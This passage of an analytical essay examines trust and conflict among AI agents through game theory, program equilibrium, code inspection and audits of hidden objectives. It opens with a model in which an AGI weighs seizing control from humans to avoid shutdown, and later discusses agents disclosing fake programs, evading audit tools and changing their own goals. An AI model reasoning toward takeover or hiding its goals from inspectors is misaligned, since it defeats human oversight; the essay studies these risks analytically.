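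value of cooperating = *r* ÷ (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

value of seizing control = γ*r* ÷ (1 − γ) − *C*.

With a reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown per period, cooperating is worth about 50 units to the AGI. Seizing control is worth 99 minus *C*, the loss the AGI takes by doing so. If *C* is below about 49, the AGI will seize control, and the game has no peaceful equilibrium. Saklakov treats alignment as a very large *C*, meaning that an aligned AGI would count harming or disobeying humans as an enormous loss.

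This result depends on the chance of shutdown, *p*. If *p* is zero, cooperating is worth 100 units and seizing control is worth at most 99, so the AGI would cooperate even if it could take over without losses. It wants only to keep running, and it threatens humans because they might shut it down. By the definitions used here, that makes it closer to a security seeker than to a greedy agent. A greedy AGI could put human resources to use. If taking them raised its reward to 1.2 a period, a takeover with few losses would be worth almost 119 units, and the AGI would attack even humans who posed no danger to it.

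Saklakov holds the chance of shutdown fixed, although he notes that an AGI expecting an imminent shutdown would have more reason to fight. Humans in his game can choose to trust the AGI, but it still factors in the 1 percent risk of shutdown when they do. At a takeover cost of 1 unit, the AGI in the example would cooperate only if that risk were below roughly one in 5,000 per period. If trusting the AGI meant never shutting it down, peace would be an equilibrium whatever the cost of takeover. Humans may be unable to make such a promise binding, which is the obstacle Fearon describes. They would also have good reasons not to want to, since the AGI could malfunction or its goals could change.

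Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt left the AGI with nothing, and the cost was again 1 unit, the AGI would need about a 52 percent chance of success to make trying worthwhile. Another assumption is that the AGI earns as much after a takeover as before. An AGI that still needed people to run power stations and replace broken hardware might earn half as much, which would make cooperating the better choice even with the 1 percent risk of shutdown.

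Saklakov's own account also casts doubt on the assumption that each side knows the other's incentives. He argues that checking whether an advanced AGI would gain from a takeover could be computationally intractable, because it would require solving planning problems that are already extremely hard for much simpler systems. Humans might then be unable to verify that an AGI would be worse off fighting them, which would give even a peaceful AGI a reason to look for a costly signal.

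## Whether reasoning alone would produce trust

A costly signal works by giving the other agent new evidence. Perfect reasoners might not need such signals if they could settle their doubts just by comparing opinions, and a well-known theorem seems to imply that they could.

### The agreement theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some claim are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. This holds even if they have seen different evidence and neither knows what the other saw.

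His example is a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out treating every bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each had made several tosses without knowing how many the other made, a report of 2/3 could reflect one toss or many. Their estimates might then still differ after one exchange, but they would reach the same number if they kept announcing their revised estimates.

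The theorem requires common knowledge, which is more than each person knowing the other's probability. Aumann gives an abstract example with four equally likely situations. Suppose the claim is that a third agent is greedy. The freight agent can tell only whether the situation is one of the first two or one of the last two, and the laboratory agent can tell only whether it is the fourth.

| Situation | Is the third agent greedy? | Freight agent's estimate | Laboratory agent's estimate |
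|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | No | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | No | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | Yes | 50% | 100% |

If the first situation is the real one, the agents' estimates differ even though each knows the other's. The laboratory agent thinks it might be in the third situation, where the freight agent would not know whether the laboratory agent's estimate was 33 percent or 100 percent. Suppose the laboratory agent now announces its estimate of 33 percent. The freight agent already knew this, so it replies that its own estimate is still 50 percent. In the third situation, the announcement would have let the freight agent rule out the fourth and drop its estimate to zero. The laboratory agent can therefore rule out the third situation and raise its own estimate to 50 percent.

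In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson found that the length of conversations like this does not explain why honest, rational people disagree, contrary to his initial conjecture. Two agents can bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages of two bits each, however much each agent knows. For agreement within 10 percentage points nine times out of ten, ε and δ are both 0.1, so the formula gives 1,000 messages, up to a constant factor.

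The calculations are much harder than the communication. Aaronson's procedure for agents with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), a quantity that equals a billion for the same figures, and he concedes that the procedure is not practical. He also points out that a conversation between perfect reasoners would look strange. If Bob had put the chance of some event at 5 percent and Alice tells him she puts it at 90, she should expect his new estimate to be 90 percent on average.

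Agents who agree can still be inaccurate. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) gives an example that amounts to two people each tossing a fair coin in private and estimating the chance that exactly one coin landed heads. Both say 50 percent, so they agree at once, even though combining their results would settle the question. Agents can also keep a mistake they share, which is why *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) states the theorem for a prior that is correct as well as common. Even two agents who correctly agree that one in four agents is greedy will both arm, because that is above the 12.5 percent limit in the earlier illustration.

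### Why a peaceful agent's word is not enough

If we apply the theorem to the agents' own goals, the dilemma looks trivial. The freight agent knows that it is a security seeker, so it puts the chance that it is greedy at zero, while the laboratory agent puts that chance at 25 percent. If the freight agent announces its estimate, and the laboratory agent knows the announcement is honest, the laboratory agent lowers its own estimate to zero after a single message.

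But a greedy freight agent would announce zero too, so the laboratory agent's estimate stays at 25 percent. This does not contradict the theorem, because the freight agent's real estimate never becomes common knowledge. Aumann writes that two people's posteriors become common knowledge if they tell each other what they are "and trust each other". The theorem therefore assumes something close to the trust it was supposed to produce.

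In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon examines why rational states fight when both would do better with a deal. Suppose two states have to divide $100, and each can instead pay $20 to fight for all of it. If their chances are even, fighting is worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split that gives them more than that. If each is sure it would win, both value fighting at $80, and no split can satisfy them. Fearon cites Aumann to argue that rational states could not keep holding such estimates if the estimates were common knowledge. If they shared what they knew, they would arrive at the same estimate and see a deal that both preferred to war. Fearon concludes that a lack of information cannot explain a war by itself, and that something must be stopping the states from disclosing what they know.

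Fearon argues that states often gain by misreporting their private information. A state that wants a better deal has reason to exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight. A state may also hide its capabilities if revealing them would leave it vulnerable or spoil its chance of a successful first strike. In Fearon's model, one state announces which interests it would fight for, and another then decides how much territory to seize. If some announcement led to a smaller seizure, every state would make that announcement, whatever its real intentions, so the listener learns nothing from it.

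On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister truthfully warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where Secretary of State Jagow had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". In 1904, Russian leaders had been almost certain of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe a Japanese announcement about the quality of Japan's forces.

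Peaceful AI agents could have similar reasons for secrecy. If the freight agent listed its defences to prove that it could not attack anyone, it would also show any greedy agent where to strike.

Baliga and Sjöström cite a later argument by Aumann that promises of restraint are especially hard to make credible in a stag hunt, because even an agent that intends to arm gains by making them. Their own "Hawk" and "Dove" messages are an exception. Fearon allows that a speaker may also become credible if it deals with the same listener often enough to have a reputation to lose.

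Agents can more easily expect honesty from each other when neither gains from the other's error. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, for example, they can compare readings and should agree quickly. Their reports are least believable when they are about whether one of them is dangerous.

### Agents with different priors

Even honest agents may fail to agree if they start with different priors. Aumann followed the economist John Harsanyi, who held that rational people can assign different probabilities only because they have different information. Aumann admitted that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily". He replied that such people may suspect each other of bias, but that explanation would not apply to perfect reasoners who knew each other to be perfect.

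Suppose the freight agent's training gave it a prior of 5 percent that an unfamiliar agent is greedy. The laboratory agent was trained on reports of break-ins, and its prior is 20 percent, which is over the 12.5 percent limit, so it arms before it has seen any evidence. Pooling their evidence would not make the two agree, because each new piece multiplies both agents' odds by the same factor. Suppose they then observed a third agent. A greedy agent is three times as likely as a security seeker to build up as described earlier, so if the third agent did this, they would put the chance that it was greedy at 14 and 43 percent. A security seeker is seven times as likely as a greedy agent not to build up, so if the third agent did not, their estimates would be about 1 and 3 percent. They would still disagree, but both could safely refrain from arming.

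Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues that rational agents cannot simply accept such a difference, because each can ask where its prior came from. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an essay on the paper, explains his condition as requiring an agent to treat the details of its own creation like any other evidence. If the laboratory agent's developer chose break-in reports because greedy agents really are common in its line of work, the choice is informative and may justify a higher prior. If the developer chose them because they were cheap, the choice is not evidence of how common greedy agents are, and the laboratory agent has no reason to be more suspicious than if its developer had chosen something else.

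Hanson concludes that agents who agree closely enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. Their priors can stay different only if they disagree about those origins, for instance because each thinks its own developer was better at tracking the truth. Cowen and Hanson suggest in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that people similarly disagree partly because each starts from the prior belief that he reasons better than others.

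AI agents would probably not meet Hanson's condition. In an online discussion, *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality*, he agreed that an agent fails the condition if it has good reason to think that a crazy programmer would have given it crazy beliefs. An AI agent might well think this about itself, and be right. It would then know that its prior was suspect, but not necessarily which prior to adopt instead.

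In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, the economist Stephen Morris (1995) doubts that rationality requires a common prior. He asks why economists let people have their own utilities but not their own probabilities, when Savage's standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person. If Morris is right, the freight agent and the laboratory agent could be honest, perfectly rational and fully aware of each other's estimates, and still disagree about how dangerous a stranger is.

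I don't expect philosophy to settle whether actual AI agents share a prior. Two agents built on the same model may have nearly the same prior whether or not rationality requires it, but agents from rival developers cannot assume their priors are that close.

### Slight doubt about what others know

If both agents are honest, share a prior and know each other to be security seekers, they are playing a stag hunt. Baliga and Sjöström see no clear reason why rational players could not refrain from arming if this is common knowledge. But restraint is still risky. With the payoffs in the earlier table, an agent that thinks the other is equally likely to arm or not gets −5 on average from restraint and −2 from arming, so arming is the safer choice.

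It takes surprisingly little to bring perfect reasoners to even odds. In Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), two players have to coordinate, but only one of them learns which of two games they are playing. In a version for the two agents, there is a 50 percent chance that an intruder is loose on their network. If there is one, each agent should arm regardless of what the other does. If there is none, the payoffs are those in the table. Only the freight agent can tell whether there is an intruder. When there is none, its computer sends an all-clear, the laboratory's computer confirms receipt, the freight agent's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on, all automatically, until a message fails to arrive. Each message has a 1 percent chance of failing.

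If the laboratory agent receives nothing, there is about a 99 percent chance of an intruder, so it arms. If the freight agent sends the all-clear and hears nothing back, either the all-clear or the confirmation failed. The all-clear is slightly more likely to have failed, because the confirmation could fail only if the all-clear had arrived. There is therefore a slightly more than even chance that the laboratory agent heard nothing and is arming, so the freight agent arms too.

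Next, suppose the laboratory agent receives the all-clear, confirms it and hears nothing more. It concludes that its confirmation is slightly more likely than not to have failed. In that case the freight agent is arming, so the laboratory agent arms too. The same argument applies after any number of messages. Even after fifty confirmations, both agents still arm, although both know that there is no intruder, each knows that the other knows it, and so on through many levels.

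Rubinstein calls his example paradoxical, and few people would arm after fifty confirmations. The argument works only if each agent follows the chain of reasoning all the way back and is sure that the other does too. If each thought the other would probably stop after a few steps, both could hold back from arming. Perfect reasoners who know that they are both perfect are therefore worse off here than people would be.

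The problem comes from how the agents share the news. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way. Suppose a broadcaster sends the all-clear separately to each agent, and each copy has a 1 percent chance of not arriving. An agent that receives its copy knows there is only a 1 percent chance that the other agent's copy was lost. That is well below the 12.5 percent limit, so both can show restraint. The broadcaster cannot enforce anything, so the agents are still in anarchy.

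Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, reached a similar result without any messages. In their games, each player observes the payoffs with a small error. To apply this to the agents, let *x* be the cost of arms, so that arming yields −*x* against a restrained partner and −(2 + *x*) against an armed one. The earlier table has *x* = 1. If *x* were below 0, arms would bring a net benefit, and an agent would arm whatever the other did. If *x* were above 8, it would never arm. Between 0 and 8, the agents are in an assurance game. Each agent observes *x* with its own small error.

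An agent whose reading is 0 thinks the other's reading is equally likely to be higher or lower. If it is lower, the other will arm, so the agent faces at least even odds of an armed partner and arms. An agent with a slightly higher reading now faces about even odds too, and the same argument applies to successively higher readings. At even odds, restraint yields −5 and arming yields −(1 + *x*), so agents with readings below 4 arm. The same reasoning, starting from 8 and moving down, shows that agents with readings above 4 will restrain. Both agents therefore arm when *x* is 1, even if their errors are tiny and both are almost certain that they would be better off unarmed.

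Carlsson and van Damme prove that, as the errors shrink toward zero, players in two-by-two games must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) describe this as roughly the best response for a player who thinks the other's two choices are equally likely. Restraint would become risk-dominant for the two agents if a change in the payoffs raised the 12.5 percent limit above 50 percent.

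The result also depends on how the agents get their information. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, report the criticism that public information can bring back more than one equilibrium. If both agents could read *x* from the same published price, and that price was accurate enough compared with their private readings, mutual restraint and mutual arming would both be possible again. They add that it is often unclear what the private readings correspond to in real life.

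### Reasoning from similarity

So far, each agent has had to guess what the other will do, but near-identical agents may not need to. If the freight agent and the laboratory agent run the same program on the same information, they will make the same choice, so each can reason that if it doesn't arm, the other won't either. Each is then choosing between mutual restraint, with a payoff of 0, and mutual arming, with a payoff of −3.

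The match does not have to be perfect. If *r* is the chance that both make the same choice, then

value of restraint = −10(1 − *r*)

value of arming = −3*r* − (1 − *r*).

Restraint is at least as good once *r* reaches 75 percent.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a sound way to choose. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should judge an act by what it indicates about the world, including what a copy is about to do. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what the act causes, and the freight agent's restraint does not cause the laboratory agent's. A freight agent that follows this theory refrains from arming only if it thinks the chance that the laboratory agent will arm is 12.5 percent or less.

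In a stag hunt, the two theories differ less than this suggests. A causal reasoner that expects to show restraint should expect its copy to do the same, which makes restraint its best choice. But if it expects to arm, it should expect the copy to arm too, which makes arming its best choice. Similarity therefore ensures that causal reasoners make the same choice, but doesn't determine which one.

The agents must also be similar in the ways that affect the choice. Two instances of the same model may have different instructions, which could make one of them greedy. Suppose that security seekers always make the same choice and that greedy agents always arm. If *p* is the chance that the partner is greedy, restraint yields −10*p* on average and arming yields −3, so an evidential reasoner restrains if *p* is at most 30 percent. The usual limit is 12.5 percent. The laboratory agent, which puts *p*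 at 25 percent, would therefore restrain if it reasoned this way, but it would arm if security seekers made the same choice only 90 percent of the time.

An agent's own goals are some evidence about its copies' goals. Suppose the freight agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a copy is greedy, as if it had seen ten earlier cases, one greedy and nine peaceful. Counting itself as another peaceful case lowers that chance only to 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. If it knew that its developer gave every copy the same goals, the chance would fall to zero.

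Differences in information also cause trouble. In the email game, even copies of one program would be in different positions, because one is always waiting for a message that the other may have sent. They could avoid the problem by choosing a rule for both positions instead of reconsidering after each message. Under a simple rule, the freight agent shows restraint whenever there is no intruder, and the laboratory agent does so whenever it receives the all-clear. When there is no intruder, this rule fails only 1 percent of the time, so the freight agent loses 0.1 units on average instead of 3, and the laboratory agent loses 0.01. But a freight agent that got no confirmation would be tempted to break the rule, so both agents would need either a theory of rational choice that requires keeping to it or some way to bind themselves.

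The agents would need to verify that they are similar, perhaps by reading each other's programs, because a greedy agent would gain by falsely claiming to be a copy.

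## Whether AI agents could read each other's goals

No government can directly observe a rival's intentions, which is why Booth and Wheeler think that uncertainty between states can never be fully resolved. AI agents are software, so one agent could in principle give another a complete copy of its program. The recipient might then learn the first agent's goals directly, or it might not need to know them.

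### Programs that restrain on condition

Suppose the freight agent and the laboratory agent each let a program decide whether to arm, and each program can read the other before it decides. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games of this kind in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Clifton (2020) reproduces his program for the prisoner's dilemma, which is a few lines long, in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk. The program compares the other program with itself, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects if they are not. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the idea back to the 1980s.

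A greedy agent has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose it gains 2 units by arming against a restrained partner, where a security seeker would lose 1, and its other payoffs are those in the earlier table. If both agents use Tennenholtz's program, each finds that the other's program matches its own, and both show restraint. If the laboratory agent is greedy and switches to a program that always arms, the programs no longer match, so the freight agent arms too. The laboratory agent then loses 3 units instead of gaining 2, and would have done better to keep Tennenholtz's program. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither agent can gain by replacing only its own program.

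The freight agent has learned nothing about the laboratory agent's goals, but it doesn't need to, because this arrangement gives even greedy agents a reason to restrain themselves. A costly signal, by contrast, shows which agents are peaceful.

Cooperation that requires the programs to be identical is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a tiny irrelevant change to one copy, such as an added comment, makes the other defect. Two developers who wrote their programs separately would never get a match.

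*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces matching with proof. It describes a kind of program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will show restraint toward it. If it finds one, it shows restraint too, and otherwise it arms. The search must fail against a program that always arms, because a sound proof system cannot prove a false statement.

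When such a program meets a copy of itself, both restrain, even though each must first prove that the other will, and what the other does depends on what it can prove in turn. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if a system can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the claim itself. Let the claim be that both programs restrain. If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and restrain, so the claim would be true. The system can prove this conditional statement, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the claim, and both programs find the proof and restrain.

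Real programs cannot search for ever, but the argument still works if they may look at long enough proofs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) confirmed this version in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, using software that checks every step.

A program can also predict another by running it, and then copy its choice. But if both programs do this, each run starts another and neither program ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) solves this with randomness. Suppose each program chooses restraint 5 percent of the time without running the other, and otherwise runs the other and copies its choice. Each run then has a 5 percent chance of ending the chain of runs, so the chain lasts about 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain chooses restraint and all the others copy it. An agent that always armed against this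 program would gain 2 units 5 percent of the time and lose 3 units otherwise, for an average loss of 2.75 units.

The two agents can use different methods. Suppose one program searches for a proof that both will show restraint, while the other simulates the first and shows restraint if the first does. Finding such a proof would lead the first program to show restraint, and the second would then do the same, so Löb's theorem applies as before.

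None of this forces the agents to be peaceful. Two programs that always arm are also in equilibrium, since neither agent gains by being the only one to show restraint. Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations to see which equilibrium a population would reach. They took eight programs for the prisoner's dilemma, matched them at random with full access to each other's code, and let the more successful ones spread. Every population ended in full cooperation. With ten programs, 97.5 percent of populations did.

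### Trading secrets safely

A program that shows restraint only on certain conditions addresses uncertainty about what the other agent will do, but not other private information, such as how strong each agent is. Fearon identified such private information as a cause of war between rational states. Clifton describes a result by the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay for when each side's strength is secret and either side can reject a settlement and fight. A settlement that always keeps the peace exists only if fighting would do enough damage, because each side, even if it is as strong as it could possibly be, must get as much from the settlement as it would expect from war.

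Suppose two agents dispute a power supply worth 100 units. Each is equally likely to be strong or weak, and knows its own strength but not the other's. A strong agent beats a weak one 80 percent of the time, equally strong agents each win half the time, and each side loses 10 units by fighting. A strong agent that doesn't know its opponent's strength therefore expects 65 units minus 10, or 55, from a fight. Two strong agents would each want at least 55 units, but there are only 100 to share. Asking them how strong they are doesn't help, because a weak agent would claim to be strong.

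If both agents knew each other's strength, they could always find a split that both would accept. Two equally strong agents would each expect 40 from fighting and could settle for 50 each. A strong agent facing a weak one would expect 70 and the weak one 10, so they could settle on 75 and 25. Both types would gain on average. But neither agent wants to reveal its strength first. If the laboratory agent revealed that it was weak, the freight agent could keep its own strength secret and raise its demands.

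In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2022), DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can commit to disclosing a secret only if the other agent has made a suitable commitment in return. The freight agent's program could disclose the agent's strength only if the laboratory agent's program does the same and accepts the split that follows. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, agents that can make such commitments need no outside mediator to reach outcomes that leave nothing to gain from further bargaining, whatever their secrets are, and that programs can come close to this.

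If two sides cannot divide a disputed territory, Clifton suggests that they run a war simulator they both trust and give the territory to whichever side wins the simulation. This would spare them the losses of an actual war. It works only if the loser accepts the result, but a program that the winner can read might bind the loser to do so.

This is the most hopeful case for AI agents. It gives them two things that states lack, a way to prevent betrayal and a safe way to share secrets, and it requires no authority above them. But each part of it assumes that agents can read and believe what they are shown.

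### Language models in games with visible code

Researchers have begun to test how well current AI systems can predict a program's behavior from its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 programs that people had written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time after the researchers removed comments and class names, and 84 percent after they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

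Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. But if two peaceful agents each had an independent 88 percent chance of reading the other correctly, both would succeed only 77 percent of the time. The test is also easier than the task a security seeker faces, because a program that cooperated for ten rounds and betrayed its partner in the eleventh would count as cooperative.

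In a second experiment, language-model agents wrote programs to play against each other. Over ten stages, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and could rewrite its own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their payoff without deceiving anyone, some to deceive where that helped, and some only to maximise their payoff. Code that seemed designed to mislead its reader was common only in the deceptive agents' programs, as judged by another model. Those agents still did not do much better than their opponents.

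The agents' programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when they mostly reacted to how the opponent had played. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, simple reciprocal strategies worked well enough that reading code added little. This is encouraging for agents that meet often over small stakes, but reciprocity would not protect an agent that could not survive a first betrayal.

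Letting every agent see its opponent's exact program did not reliably favour honesty in the long run. When the more successful types of agent could spread, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, where players moved around a grid collecting coins, the agents that only maximised their payoff took over.

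Agents outside an experiment would usually see less than that. To study partial views, Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that its information removed. Each program cooperated only if it assigned a high enough probability to facing a program it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 80 percent, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When the required probability was 100 percent, only full transparency was enough.

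These figures depend on eight hand-picked programs and on an assumption about an unsolved problem in mathematics. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to cooperation, but there was no single threshold. More generally, a partial view is enough for agents willing to act without certainty. A security seeker with the earlier payoffs, for example, will show restraint if it is at least 87.5 percent sure that its partner will too.

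### Whether the disclosed program is the one in charge

A greedy agent's simplest trick would be to show one program and run another. Clifton gives the example of two robots that play a prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's code, but nothing guarantees that this code decides which button the other robot presses, a problem he calls a credibility gap.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each agent can change what its program does without changing what the other agent observes, the equilibria in which agents do not randomise lead to exactly the same outcomes as if the programs were secret. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents then defect. Two security seekers are better off, because mutual restraint is an equilibrium of their game even with secret programs. But they lose the protection against greedy partners and have to guess each other's goals.

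Testing a program without reading it has a similar weakness. The freight agent's program could behave well in the laboratory agent's trial cases and differently in all others. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests deter this only if the program cannot tell a test from a real encounter.

A chip might narrow the gap by producing a signed record of the program it has loaded, which another agent could compare with the disclosed code. The laboratory agent would then have to trust whoever made the chip. The record would also cover only one machine, and the freight agent might be running a second program in another data centre. Large amounts of computing power are harder to hide than software, because they need buildings and electricity. The laboratory agent might therefore be able to confirm that the freight agent has no large hidden reserve of computing power, even if it could never be sure that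 it had seen every copy of the freight agent's code.

### Finding goals in a model's weights

Even when the agents have closed this gap, the program may be hard to interpret. Tennenholtz's program is only a few lines long, and anyone can see what it does. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, none of which obviously corresponds to a goal, so an agent could share all of its weights and still leave the reader unsure what its goals are.

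In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested how well people can find a language model's hidden goal. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring systems that developers use to train models, and to do so without admitting it. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data and using an interpretability technique that breaks a model's internal activity into more meaningful parts. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

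Four teams are too few to establish a success rate, but the difference in access matters because rivals are most likely to grant the kind that the one unsuccessful team had. The freight agent's developer would probably let a competitor send questions to its model, but it would be much less willing to hand over the weights, which anyone could then run, or training data that might include its customers' records.

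The auditors' task was also easier because they were looking for something the researchers had put there. A security seeker wants to establish that a greedy goal is absent, and a search that finds nothing may have missed it.

An imperfect audit can still be informative, just as a costly signal can be even when some greedy agents copy it. Suppose audits detect a greedy goal three times in four and never flag a peaceful agent as greedy. A clean audit would then lower the laboratory agent's suspicion of the freight agent from 25 percent to about 8, which is low enough for the laboratory agent to choose restraint.

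However, that calculation uses a fixed detection rate. A greedy agent that knew which tools its rivals used would try to evade them, and its developer might train it to. If it evaded them half the time instead of a quarter, a clean audit would leave the suspicion at about 14 percent, and the laboratory agent would arm. Goals also don't necessarily become easier to read as AI improves. Developers have reported that some of their newer models are harder to monitor than earlier ones.

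### What disclosure gives away

Reading the freight agent's program could also show a greedy agent where to attack it. Whether the freight agent should take that risk depends on how much damage a break-in would do. Suppose there is an 18 percent chance that the laboratory agent is greedy, and that a greedy agent could use the disclosure to do 50 units of damage. The expected loss from disclosure is then 9 units. Since trust is worth 3 units a round, it would have to last more than three rounds for the benefit to exceed that loss.

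Agents may be able to prove that they are peaceful without revealing everything about themselves. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The freight agent might use one to show that its program never arms first without revealing how its defences work. Clifton mentions that physical versions, which researchers have studied for uses outside computing, might also close credibility gaps. But the freight agent would first have to turn "I am a security seeker" into a precise mathematical statement about its program. That is feasible for a rule about arming, but nobody knows how to do it for the goals of a large language model.

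The two agents could also let a third party inspect them and report only its conclusion about their goals. The inspector would need no power over them, so they would remain in anarchy, but both would have to trust it. States have sometimes let each other carry out limited inspections. Clifton cites the Treaty on Open Skies, under which members allowed flights over their territory to monitor military activity.

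Such inspections check conduct, which is often easier to verify than goals. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, propose such checks for governments that might race to build superintelligent AI. They assume that states mainly want security, and describe the race as a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. States could then avoid the race by verifying that nobody has a superintelligence project, without judging each other's motives. Katzke and Futerman argue that this is practical because such a project would look very different from civilian uses of AI.

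That last claim is open to doubt, because the most capable AI systems may be developed from commercial ones. It clearly fails for the freight agent's reserve, where the laboratory agent would learn little about what the machines are for by counting them.

Transparency can also make some conflicts worse. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees him do it. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. Clifton worries that AI systems might similarly race to be the first to bind themselves to carrying out a threat. An agent has less reason to make such a commitment if nobody can see it. But agents that watch each other closely may notice the other side preparing a commitment in time to avoid making one themselves. Clifton leaves open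 which effect is stronger.

### Predicting an equal

An agent that can read another's program may still not know what it will do, especially if that program is itself trying to predict the reader. Duclaux and colleagues settle one case, in which a cautious program meets a lenient one. The cautious program arms unless it can prove that the other will hold back, while the lenient program holds back unless it can prove that the other will arm. The result is that the cautious program arms and the lenient one holds back, however long the proofs they can search.

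The reason is that swapping the words "arm" and "restrain" in the cautious program produces the lenient one. The same swap turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. Since the cautious program never restrains against a partner that arms, it must arm while the lenient program restrains. With the earlier payoffs, the agent with the lenient program loses 10 units and the other loses 1. Neither program contains an error, and both agents could be security seekers with complete access to each other's code. They would have avoided these losses if both had chosen the cautious program.

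A cautious program can also arm against a partner that was certain to show restraint. Suppose the partner searches for a reason to arm and shows restraint if it finds none. To predict this, the cautious program has to prove that the partner's search will fail. That proof may be too long for the cautious program to examine, even though both programs have the same search limit. In some of these cases, mathematicians do not know whether a short enough proof exists. Hidden goals do not cause this uncertainty, and more computing power does not help if the partner also has more and uses it to search further.

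Simulating another agent also takes computing power. If the freight agent uses all its computing power to decide what to do, the laboratory agent needs about as much to run a copy of it, and must do so before the decision is due. A rough prediction takes less computing power but brings back some of the uncertainty that reading the code was supposed to remove. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of each other's policies, because program equilibrium in its original form is very hard to put into practice.

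An agent that wants others to trust it can avoid most of this by making itself easy to predict. The freight agent could plan deliveries in ways nobody else can follow, but let a short program control its reserve and release it only after an attack. The laboratory agent would then need to understand only that program. This seems the most practical use of program equilibrium for complex agents, although it works only if the program really controls the reserve.

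### Goals that change

Jervis's worry that a peaceful state may not stay peaceful also applies to agents that can inspect each other's code, although inspection can reveal some future changes. If the freight agent's code contains a rule that ends its restraint next March, or a settled plan to modify itself, a careful reader can find it. But the agent's developer may also retrain it for a new customer or sell it to a company with different aims. Those decisions are not in the code, and the developer may not have made them yet.

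Repeated inspection helps if the laboratory agent can respond in time. Suppose an attack takes 6 days to prepare and a defence takes 3, as in the example of the leading AI and its rival. The laboratory agent inspects once a day. If the freight agent becomes greedy just after an inspection, the laboratory agent finds out a day later and has its defence ready on the fourth day. With weekly inspections, the attack could come before the next one. In general, an agent can safely wait if

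time between inspections + time to prepare a defence < time to prepare an attack.

With these figures, inspections must be less than 3 days apart. If a defence took longer to prepare than an attack, no schedule of inspections would be frequent enough. The safety of waiting therefore depends on the balance between offence and defence.

AI agents can also change themselves or build successors, which Clifton lists among the ways they may differ from people. The freight agent might keep its promise never to arm but build another agent that had made no such promise. A conditional program would have to cover this case by showing restraint only as long as its partner and everything the partner builds do the same.

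An agent may change its goals because others can read them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an advanced AI might alter its own goals to become better at cooperating, bargaining, promising or threatening. This would work only if other agents could observe at least part of its goals.

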